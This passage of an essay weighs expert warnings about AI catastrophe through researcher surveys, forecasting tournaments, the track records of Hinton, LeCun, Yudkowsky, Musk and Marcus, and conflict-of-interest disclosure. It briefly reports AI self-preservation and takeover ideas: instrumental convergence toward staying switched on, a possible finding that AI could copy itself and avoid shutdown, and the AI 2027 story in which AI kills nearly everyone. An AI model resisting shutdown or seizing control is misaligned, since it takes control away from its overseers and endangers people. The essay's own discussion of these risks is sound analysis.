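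She is more concerned that the question combines extinction with "disempowerment". Some respondents wrote in comments that they had disasters other than extinction in mind, so newspapers may be misrepresenting the answers when they report them as a chance of extinction. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) also reports that individual answers ranged from 0% to 100%, which means that many respondents must be badly wrong.

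*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that AI researchers understand AI systems but have no track record of predicting anything like general AI. The researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Grace herself does not treat the answers as reliable forecasts. She thinks they are valuable because they disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. They do disprove it, but they are poor evidence that the true risk is nearer 5% than 0.5% or 30%.

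Researchers may have become more worried since. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of respondents to a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

### Do people worry more when they know the safety research?

AI Impacts asked researchers how much they had thought about the subject but did not test what they knew. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field came closer to testing knowledge by asking participants to rate how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from a large machine-learning conference, and 111 took part.

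Everyone in the sample knew at least a little about machine-learning algorithms, but most were unfamiliar with the safety literature. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. It means that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. This tendency is a main reason advocates expect unintended aims, the second premise, to cause trouble.

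People who knew these ideas worried more. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

The evidence for this is thin. Only about 26 people knew scalable oversight well, so the 15% is about four of them. The sample also included up to ten safety researchers, most from the Cambridge fellowship that funded Field's work. If all ten knew the term and none agreed with the statement, four of the other 16 agreed, or 25%, and the gap narrows considerably. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation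 in that belief. People who already fear AI also have more reason to read about its dangers, so the worry may have come before the knowledge.

Familiarity with some of the terms may reflect membership of a community more than knowledge. "Coherent extrapolated volition" is Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. A researcher could understand the dangers of current models very well without having heard of it. Field also asked participants to read a short passage, usually a warning about technology, which hardly changed their opinions. If they doubted mainly out of ignorance, one might expect the passage to have had more effect, though one excerpt is a weak test.

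Field also found that safety researchers were slightly less familiar with the harder machine-learning concepts, which is roughly what Brooks would have predicted. Field relates this to the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between an "engineering" approach, which starts from problems in existing systems, and a "philosophy" approach, which reasons about the limit of very advanced ones. The table gives average agreement with three statements on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

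| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Existing methods can produce general AI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People in industry were, if anything, a little less worried than academics. This is weak evidence against the idea that working in industry makes people exaggerate the danger, though at most 18 people were from industry and few of them can have worked at a frontier company. Both groups also doubted that existing methods would lead to general AI, so some of their calm may have come from expecting slow progress rather than from confidence that people could control a very capable system.

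### Why the three Turing Award winners disagree

Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun understand neural networks about as well as anyone alive, and they shared a prize for the same work. Alexander notes that when Hinton left Google in 2023, he gave a 10% to 50% chance that AI would destroy humanity. Bengio gave a 20% probability of catastrophe that year, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). *The Economics of p(doom)* lists LeCun at 0%.

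Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are far from independent, so it would be a mistake to count them as two votes to one. LeCun worked in Hinton's laboratory as a young researcher and later worked with Bengio at Bell Labs. If the three were neutral and independent, and each was like the fictitious expert who warns of 80% of real dangers and 10% of unreal ones, two warnings and one reassurance would raise a listener's estimate that the danger is real from 10% to 61%. Given their shared background, the fact that they disagree is more informative than which side has the majority, because the disagreement does not come from one of them having failed to learn how neural networks work.

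They disagree partly about where the technology is going. Hinton was alarmed when he realised that many copies of a digital model can each learn something different and then pool it all by combining their numbers, whereas people have to explain things to one another slowly in words. LeCun gave a mathematical reason in 2023 for thinking language models a dead end. If each word a model produces has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, the probability that an answer of n words is correct is

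(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 10,000 words would be correct about once in 22,000 attempts. The algebra is right, but the result holds only if a model can never recover from a mistake. Current systems can produce very long proofs because they often detect their errors, try again and use other programs to check the result. LeCun could say that such checking is the kind of redesign he was asking for. But he still underestimated what engineers could get out of language models, despite having a great deal of contributory expertise.

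LeCun's deeper reason for calm is that he expects future AI to have a different design, with objectives and safety limits built in. He compares the task to making jet engines reliable, which took engineers years of work. He may be right that such a design is possible, but competing companies might not wait or pay for it if a more dangerous design worked sooner. Judging what they would do requires knowledge of institutions, and none of the three won the Turing Award for work on that subject.

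## Whose predictions have come true?

When experts as well qualified as Hinton and LeCun disagree about the danger, a listener can ask which of them has been right before. Goldman thought a track record was perhaps the best reason for a novice to believe an expert. But a forecast of extinction cannot be added to anyone's record in time to help, even if people survive to check it.

Suppose one forecaster gives humanity a 6% chance of dying out by 2100 and another gives it 1%. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. If it survives, the first forecaster will have given that outcome a 94% probability and the second 99%. After waiting more than seventy years, a listener who had trusted both equally should then favour the second by odds of only 99 to 94, or about 51% to 49%. Survival would be strong evidence only against a forecaster who had been nearly certain of extinction.

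*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, written by the planners of the largest forecasting tournament on the subject, argues that debates about these risks stall because "we lack reliable ways to weigh clashing claims". It proposes scoring people strictly on near-term questions and looking for ways to make progress on the distant ones.

### Scoring a single forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Let p be the probability a forecaster gave to an event, and let o be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Then

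B = (p − o)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. An answer of 50% always scores 0.25. Some tournaments also add the error on the opposite outcome, which doubles every score. Forecasters cannot improve their average by exaggerating. If a danger has a 10% chance, someone who says 10% can expect a score of 0.09, while someone who says 50% to attract attention can expect 0.25.

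In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Google DeepMind's system scored 35 points out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). In 2022, several people had estimated how likely AI was to reach that standard.

| Forecaster | Probability of gold by 2025 | Brier score |
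|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Paul Christiano | 8% | 0.85 |
| AI experts in the same tournament as the superforecasters | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 |

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano, who was betting against Yudkowsky, worked out how much the result should affect their reputations. Yudkowsky had given AI a 16% chance of winning gold and Christiano had given it 8%, so if AI won gold, a listener who had trusted them equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight. If it did not, Christiano would deserve only 1.1 times the weight (92 ÷ 84). He added that neither of them had thought very carefully about the question, so it would also be reasonable to change one's mind very little. By the same arithmetic, a listener who had trusted Yudkowsky and the superforecasters equally should now give Yudkowsky about seven times the weight, but this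 is a single event, and even Yudkowsky thought gold was unlikely.

The scores also make everyone look worse than they were. The tournament asked in which year an AI would win gold. The "by 2025" figures come from those forecasts, with 2025 as the cut-off because an AI won gold that year. Even for an ideal forecaster, some events come earlier than expected and others later, so the probabilities they gave to events happening by the time they did would average about 50%, not 100%. The fair criticism of the superforecasters is that their probabilities were far below 50% on this question and others like it.

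Whether a prediction has come true also depends on how strictly one defines the event. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* describes a system from the start-up Harmonic that produced computer-checkable proofs for five of the six problems, and one from ByteDance that solved four. But people first had to rewrite the questions in a form the systems could use, and the systems then needed days. A forecaster who had meant "under the same conditions as the pupils" would not have counted these results.

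### What the tournament found

The superforecasters and AI experts took part in a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Superforecasters are people who have done unusually well in earlier tournaments, mostly on questions about the following two years. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other threats.

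According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters then discussed the questions with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. Finally, the organisers merged the groups, and participants argued again before revising their forecasts. They could win prize money for accuracy and for persuading others. Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that the organisers hoped the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to agree, but they did not, according to the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

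| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Of the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been the ones most willing to spend months discussing existential risk.

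The organisers also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts, because nobody could score the answers about 2100. Those who did this best gave lower probabilities of extinction from every source. The test measures knowledge of other people's opinions, which could all be wrong, though those who did best may also have understood the arguments better.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The researchers suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs when they don't risk an embarrassing score. They may be right, but someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only when it surpasses people would also predict that the next few years will be fairly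 ordinary and that the century will be terrible.

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* includes four questions about AI. The first three in this table concern scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

| Question | Superforecasters' probability of what happened | Experts' probability |
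|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters were less accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, with the experts making the larger errors. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Because the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, their better AI forecasts may partly reflect a general habit of expecting progress in the subject they work on.

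Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasters beat a rule that assumed nothing would change. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat a rule that extended existing trends.

Forecasters' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk, which is the most important result for judging warnings. The test is weak, because few of the questions were about AI and many were about things that seldom change, so a high score often meant only that someone had expected little to happen. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that general AI exists. The superforecasters put this at 1% and the AI experts at 9%, but Hadshar, who wrote up these forecasts with the institute, lists only five AI experts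 who answered the question.

### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI since that tournament. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares predictions made over about 18 months with what happened. Some of the predictions come from a panel of 339 experts that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in November 2025, and others are Todd's own.

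| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
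| Combined annual rate of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 |

Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated the speed of AI progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but a listener who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have predicted progress well. The people with the most money at stake were therefore among the better forecasters, and ignoring them would have produced a larger error than believing them. They had an incentive to exaggerate, but they had also seen the next models.

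Todd has his own leanings. He co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation from the effective altruism movement that encourages people to work on AI risk, and in March 2025 he argued that general AI might well arrive by 2030. But he also records his failed predictions. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving such a mathematics problem by the end of 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86. He says he did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one.

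A larger worry is that Todd measured test scores, which are easy to check and which developers work hard to raise. Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. This favours the view of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, who expect AI to change society slowly even if its abilities improve quickly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warned readers not to adopt their view merely because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them, and by the same logic an impressive model does not refute it.

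### How fast is "AI 2027" coming true?

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Understanding AI summarises it as an almost month-by-month story in which AI reaches human ability and then rapidly improves itself. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone around 2030.

The latest grading, which Todd cites, finds that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in the story. Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, was grading its own work, but anyone can compare the text with the news. The story underestimated how much money the leading company would make. It had that company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was actually earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

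The story reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, at about the end of 2027, some 33 months after publication. At 90% of that pace it would take 37 months, and at 70% it would take 47, which puts it between spring 2028 and spring 2029. This assumes that the remaining progress is no harder than the progress so far. The authors set the story in the year they thought most probable, but their median date was later because there are many more ways to be very late than very early.

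The predictions that have scored well so far are about computer science and revenue. The part of *AI 2027* in which an AI turns on people is still in the future, so Kokotajlo has earned credibility about the speed of progress but little about its outcome.

### Yudkowsky, Hinton and Musk

Yudkowsky's early forecasts were poor. In June 2022 Ben Garfinkel of GovAI argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that people worried about AI trusted Yudkowsky's judgement too much. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology "no later than 2010", and thought it would destroy humanity by default. In 2001 he wrote that the AI his small institute planned to build would surpass people "probably around 2008 or 2010". In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he argued that one small team with a few insights and not much computing power might leap far ahead of everyone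 else. Progress since then has come mostly from many competitors using enormous amounts of computing power.

Defenders replied that Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the worst of these mistakes and had long since disowned them. They also objected that Garfinkel had selected failures and omitted successes, such as taking AI seriously when hardly anyone else did. Garfinkel had not set out to write a balanced list, so his essay cannot show how often Yudkowsky is wrong. But youth does not excuse the position Yudkowsky took in the 2008 debate, when he was nearly 30. His nanotechnology forecast is also more relevant than its age suggests, because it resembles his later argument about AI. In both, a technology arrives suddenly and kills everyone unless somebody has prepared.

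He has done better since. Besides making the Olympiad forecast, he attacked a well-known model by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy in 2021. The model compared computers with brains to estimate when transformative AI would arrive, and he called this kind of reasoning "the trick that never works". Cotra's median date was 2050 in 2020, and by 2022 she had moved it to 2040. Astral Codex Ten quoted a reader who had once suspected such forecasters of predicting AI too early because they hoped to live to see it, but who came to think their biases had led them to predict it too late. If so, forecasters may distort their predictions as much by trying to sound sensible as by trying to sound alarming.

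Yudkowsky's main claim is that anyone who builds superintelligence with present methods will kill everybody. The claim has no date, so nobody can check it until someone does so.

Critics of Hinton usually quote his remark at a Toronto conference in November 2016: "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it "completely obvious" that within five years AI would read medical scans better than radiologists. Ten years later hospitals still need radiologists, and Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, reports that Hinton has admitted the mistake. Bolt, who writes for the conservative site Townhall, counts the mistake against warnings about AI in general.

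Hinton is usually quoted without his next remark, that it might take ten years. Leaving it out makes him look more rash than he was, but those ten years have now passed too, and his prediction about jobs has still not come true. He had mixed a claim about software with a claim about a profession. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to other doctors, perform procedures and take legal responsibility, and AI can help them read more scans without replacing them.

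Hinton has a much better record on what neural networks can learn. He worked on them for decades while most of the field thought them a dead end. In a 2018 lecture quoted by Fortune (2026), he said it worked "much better to have a system that has no linguistic knowledge whatsoever" built in, because the system acquires that knowledge in training. Language models have since proved him right. His warning of extinction depends on both kinds of judgement, about what networks will be able to do and about how people and institutions will respond.

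Musk's dates have repeatedly been too early. In July 2020 he told the New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In March 2024 he wrote that it would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", which the AI Forecast Ledger marks as missed. Both forecasts pointed to about 2025, so he had not postponed the date. He had also promised in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017. Listeners can reasonably add several years to any date he gives.

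### LeCun and Marcus

People who doubted language models have also made bad forecasts. In a January 2022 interview, LeCun said that when someone pushes a table, an object on it moves too, and that he believed no text in the world explained this. He said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text was "never going to learn about this". Within about a year, models were answering correctly when asked what would happen to the object.

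Models also answer new questions of the same kind as LeCun's example. His defenders can say that the answers about the original example proved little, because his remark was famous by then and later models may have been trained on text that discussed it, but that objection doesn't apply to the new questions. Like Bender and Koller with their sum, LeCun moved too quickly from a theory about understanding to a forecast about performance.

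LeCun was right about something more important, the role of unsupervised learning, in which a network learns from raw data without labels. In 2016, the year of Hinton's remark on radiologists, he compared intelligence to a cake and said that unsupervised learning was the bulk of it. Most researchers were then working with labelled data or rewards. Companies now build every leading model mainly this way, though he was thinking more of images and video than of text.

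Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before OpenAI released GPT-4. Many readers remember only the title, which was badly wrong as a forecast of what larger models could do. In the article, Marcus argued that bigger networks would remain unreliable and would need to be combined with programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. His argument has proved more accurate than the title, since language models still invent facts, and the mathematical systems that made headlines in 2026 relied on rule-based proof checkers.

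Early in 2024 Marcus made some precise forecasts that proved largely correct: several companies would match GPT-4 that year, no one would find a robust way to stop models inventing facts, and profits would be modest. But in July 2025 he dismissed a forecast by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as "pure fantasy". Todd counts that forecast among the few that anticipated AI's progress in mathematics. Schmidt invests in AI companies, so anyone who trusted Marcus over him because of that financial interest would have been wrong about this forecast.

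LeCun and Marcus were most clearly wrong about what AI could not do, while Hinton and Musk were most clearly wrong about how soon it would do something. A single success disproves the claim that AI will never do a task, but after a predicted date passes, the event can still happen later. The critics' errors therefore look more final, even when the advocates' errors were just as large.

### Scorecards that decide the result in advance

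The AI Forecast Ledger tracks 11 forecasts. By September 2026 it had settled five of them and marked only one, the Olympiad gold, as a hit. Besides the forecasts by Hinton and Musk, the misses were Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. This 20% success rate doesn't necessarily contradict Todd's finding that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd looked at how large the errors were, while the Ledger collects "the loudest public predictions" and counts a forecast that comes true three months late as a miss, just like one that never comes true.

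Altman's entry also shows how hard it is to grade vague wording. He had written that in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'". A forecast that something "may" happen cannot be false. His Brier score for the miss would be 0.81 if he meant 90% and 0.09 if he meant 30%. The Ledger treats the sentence as a firm prediction, but Altman could say he never made one.

Vague warnings have the same defect. In November 2014 Musk wrote, in an online comment he soon deleted, that there was a risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" with AI within five years, "10 years at most". He did not say what would count as seriously dangerous. Sympathetic readers could therefore cite deaths involving driverless cars as fulfilment, while sceptics could point out that civilisation was in good order in 2024, and neither group would learn anything about his judgement.

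### Have the advocates cried wolf?

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists failed forecasts going back to 1958, when Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 Simon expected machines to be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, and the mathematician I. J. Good thought a machine far cleverer than people would probably exist before 2000. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec was confident that there would be humanlike computers by around 2010. The site's web address compares such forecasters to the boy who cried wolf.

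A list of failures cannot show how often forecasters fail, because it leaves out the successes. Many entries are also hopeful predictions rather than warnings. Simon was looking forward to thinking machines, so his mistake is evidence that experts misjudge how long AI takes, not that they invent dangers. Several of the predicted events did happen, but later than forecast. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, 39 years after the prediction instead of ten.

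Some warnings about AI's dangers have also been false alarms. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam in bulk. It released the model that November, having found "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and critics have cited the episode ever since. In 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos models because they were so good at breaking into computers. That concern was much better founded, but someone who remembered only GPT-2 would have dismissed it.

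False alarms should lower trust in the person who raises them, but by how much depends on how often that person calls when nothing is there. Suppose a wolf comes on one night in a hundred, and the boy always calls when it does but also calls on one quiet night in five. The chance of a wolf when he calls is

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2) = 4.8%

About nineteen in twenty of the boy's calls are false, but each call makes a wolf nearly five times as likely as on an ordinary night. The villagers should still get up if losing the flock would be more than about 21 times as bad as a wasted walk. If the boy called every night, they could ignore him, but they would have to look out for wolves themselves. Likewise, people could ignore a public figure who predicted disaster whatever the evidence, but they would have to watch for the danger themselves. One conspicuous wrong prediction, like Sagan's about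 the Kuwaiti oil fires, does not make a scientist that kind of figure.

The superforecasters of 2022 took the "cried wolf" argument seriously. Hadshar quotes one team's summary of the case for expecting slow progress, which noted that AI had been around for about 75 years, "with many optimistic predictions in that time period" that had not allowed for the difficulties. This was a sensible starting point, but the fastest progress in the field's history came soon afterward. Past premature forecasts are a reason to expect delay, but they become a poor guide once there is direct evidence that the technology has started to work.

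### Being right about AI's abilities is not being right about catastrophe

If those who worry about AI also predicted its abilities better, that would not by itself show that they are right about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute tested the strength of this inference in spring 2023, when it had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, argue for eight weeks. Open Philanthropy paid for the project and helped choose the worried participants. The median worried participant put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25% at the start and 20% at the end. The median sceptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%.

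Both groups expected very powerful AI. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. If a catastrophe requires such AI, the sceptics put the chance that powerful AI would lead to one at about 1 in 750, and the worried group put it at about 1 in 4 or 5. Evidence that powerful AI is coming can do little to settle that disagreement, because both groups already expected it.

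The two groups disagreed about what would happen next. The worried group argued that more intelligent species have often driven others extinct, as people did with large mammals on most continents. The sceptics pointed out that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group expected that in 2045 AI would replace people as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics expected this in about 2450.

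The participants also looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down without human help. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Most questions about AI's abilities or its effect on the economy would narrow it less. The surprises in Todd's table are mostly about abilities or the economy, so they should change people's expectations about when powerful AI will arrive much more than their estimates of how likely it is to kill them.

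A person can forecast AI's abilities correctly and still lower their estimate of the danger. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their figures said they had done so because GPT-4 had made politicians and the public pay more attention to the risk. Some sceptics did not find their own low figures reassuring. One wrote that "there should be no difference in the policy response" to a 1% and a 25% chance of losing most of humanity, because both were far too high.

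## What would make such warnings easier to judge?

In June, the Washington AI Network asked Americans about their trust in institutions. Independent scientists were the most trusted group, and chief executives rated poorly (*New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide*, 2026). Thompson's tests for a severe conflict of interest would also favor independent scientists over chief executives.

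The rule is hard to apply because most of the scientists who understand AI also work on it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed thousands of Americans between 2023 and 2025 and found that they trusted AI scientists less than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they feared that AI scientists' work has dangerous unintended consequences (ScienceBlog, *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*). Politics also affects trust. In October 2025, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults and found that AI itself was not a polarised issue, but that Republicans and Democrats differed over whether scientists keep the public's interests in mind.

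Poll answers also depend on the question. Harici's *US public trust in artificial intelligence drops* reports that when Gallup asked in 2026, "Do you trust businesses to use AI responsibly?", 31% said they did not trust them at all. This question is about companies' conduct rather than their honesty, so someone could distrust the companies completely because they believed the executives' warnings.

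The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that Americans who scored badly on its quiz about AI were more likely to look to AI companies for guidance on development, as were people who called themselves experts or worked in technology. The institute campaigns for regulation and wrote the quiz, so somebody else should check the link it reports between knowledge and support for strict rules.

Campaigners have tested messages too. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tried several themes on 1,063 people, and existential risk was the least effective with every demographic group, while jobs and children did best. An advocate who only wanted to stir up the public would therefore talk about something else, which is slight evidence that those who keep talking about extinction are sincere. Because the test compared only themes, researchers would still have to show people the same warning under different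 names to learn how much the speaker matters.

### Disclosure

The most common remedy is to make speakers disclose their interests. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. The idea is that listeners who know about a bias will allow for it.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, used jars of coins to test the effect of disclosing a conflict of interest. Cain's dissertation, of the same title, gives the details. Some of the 147 students were advisers, who could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. The others saw the jar from about three feet away for ten seconds, read an adviser's suggestion and guessed the jar's value. Guessers earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, but others earned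 more the further it exceeded the true value. In half of those cases, the guesser saw a note disclosing this in large bold type under the suggestion.

| Average over six jars (true average $18.16) | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guesser's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
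| Guesser's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure made the advice $4 worse. Guessers marked it down by only about $2.50 more than when the conflict was hidden, and that difference could have been chance. Individual guesses were further from the truth when the conflict was disclosed. Their average, in the last column, is very accurate only because very high and very low guesses cancelled out.

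Cain and colleagues give two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. Some advisers exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount their advice, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. Others feel it is acceptable to exaggerate to a listener who has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing.

The coin experiment was flawed because nearly everyone underestimated the value of the coins, so a modest exaggeration often brought guessers closer to the truth by accident. In a second experiment, 261 people estimated the prices of four Pittsburgh houses, which had sold for about $190,000 on average, and each guesser kept the same adviser throughout. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000. Those with an undisclosed conflict of interest suggested $236,000, and those who had to write out a disclosure by hand suggested $255,000.

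Listeners struggle to ignore a number even when they want to. Cain and Moore asked 112 students for the population of the United States (281 million at the time), after suggesting either 141 million or 422 million. They warned some students that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up or down. The warning made no measurable difference. A voter who hears an executive put the chance of catastrophe at 25% may therefore stay close to that figure after deciding to disregard it.

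Later work has not settled how far this applies outside the laboratory. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran another coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect, and concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Other experiments have found that disclosure helps, but Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that it works best in experiments that make the adviser's lying unrealistically obvious. Real advisers are usually biased without knowing it, and an executive who honestly overestimates a danger does not look like a liar.

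Disclosure would reveal more about think tanks, academics and newsletter writers, whose funding is less obvious, than about Amodei, who is already known to own shares in Anthropic. It also helps specialists more than audiences. Researchers could compare sponsored drug trials with others only because they knew who had paid for them. Comparison can help ordinary listeners as well. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it side by side with unbiased advice. A committee that hears from an AI executive could therefore hear from an academic with no stake in the company in the same session.

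### Divestment and recusal

In *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, Don Moore concludes from the experiments that the conflicts themselves are the problem and that institutions should try to eliminate them. A speaker can eliminate a conflict by selling the stake (divestment), as Hendrycks did with Gray Swan, or by staying out of the decision (recusal).

Divestment removes only the financial conflict of interest. A founder who sold every share in an AI company would still want it to succeed, and would still have friends there and a reputation to defend. Selling is also an ambiguous signal, because someone who expects their warning to lead to strict laws has a selfish reason to sell before giving it.

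The larger drawback is lost knowledge. Frontier companies pay their staff partly in shares, so a rule that only people without a stake may advise the government would exclude nearly everyone who has recently trained a leading model. In the earlier fictitious example, a well-informed speaker who stood to gain from warning persuaded a listener more than a neutral outsider who understood very little. A strict rule would often replace well-informed advisers who have a stake with neutral ones who understand little.

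As a compromise, the US Institute of Medicine recommended in 2011 that panels writing clinical guidelines have chairs with no conflicts of interest and only a minority of members with conflicts. A panel can also question a conflicted expert as a witness and then vote without them. An inquiry into AI could do the same, as long as enough of its members could tell when the witness was leaving something out.

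### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluation aims to give independent people an insider's knowledge. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun such work. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, and SecureBio and Accenture also act as evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require redactions.

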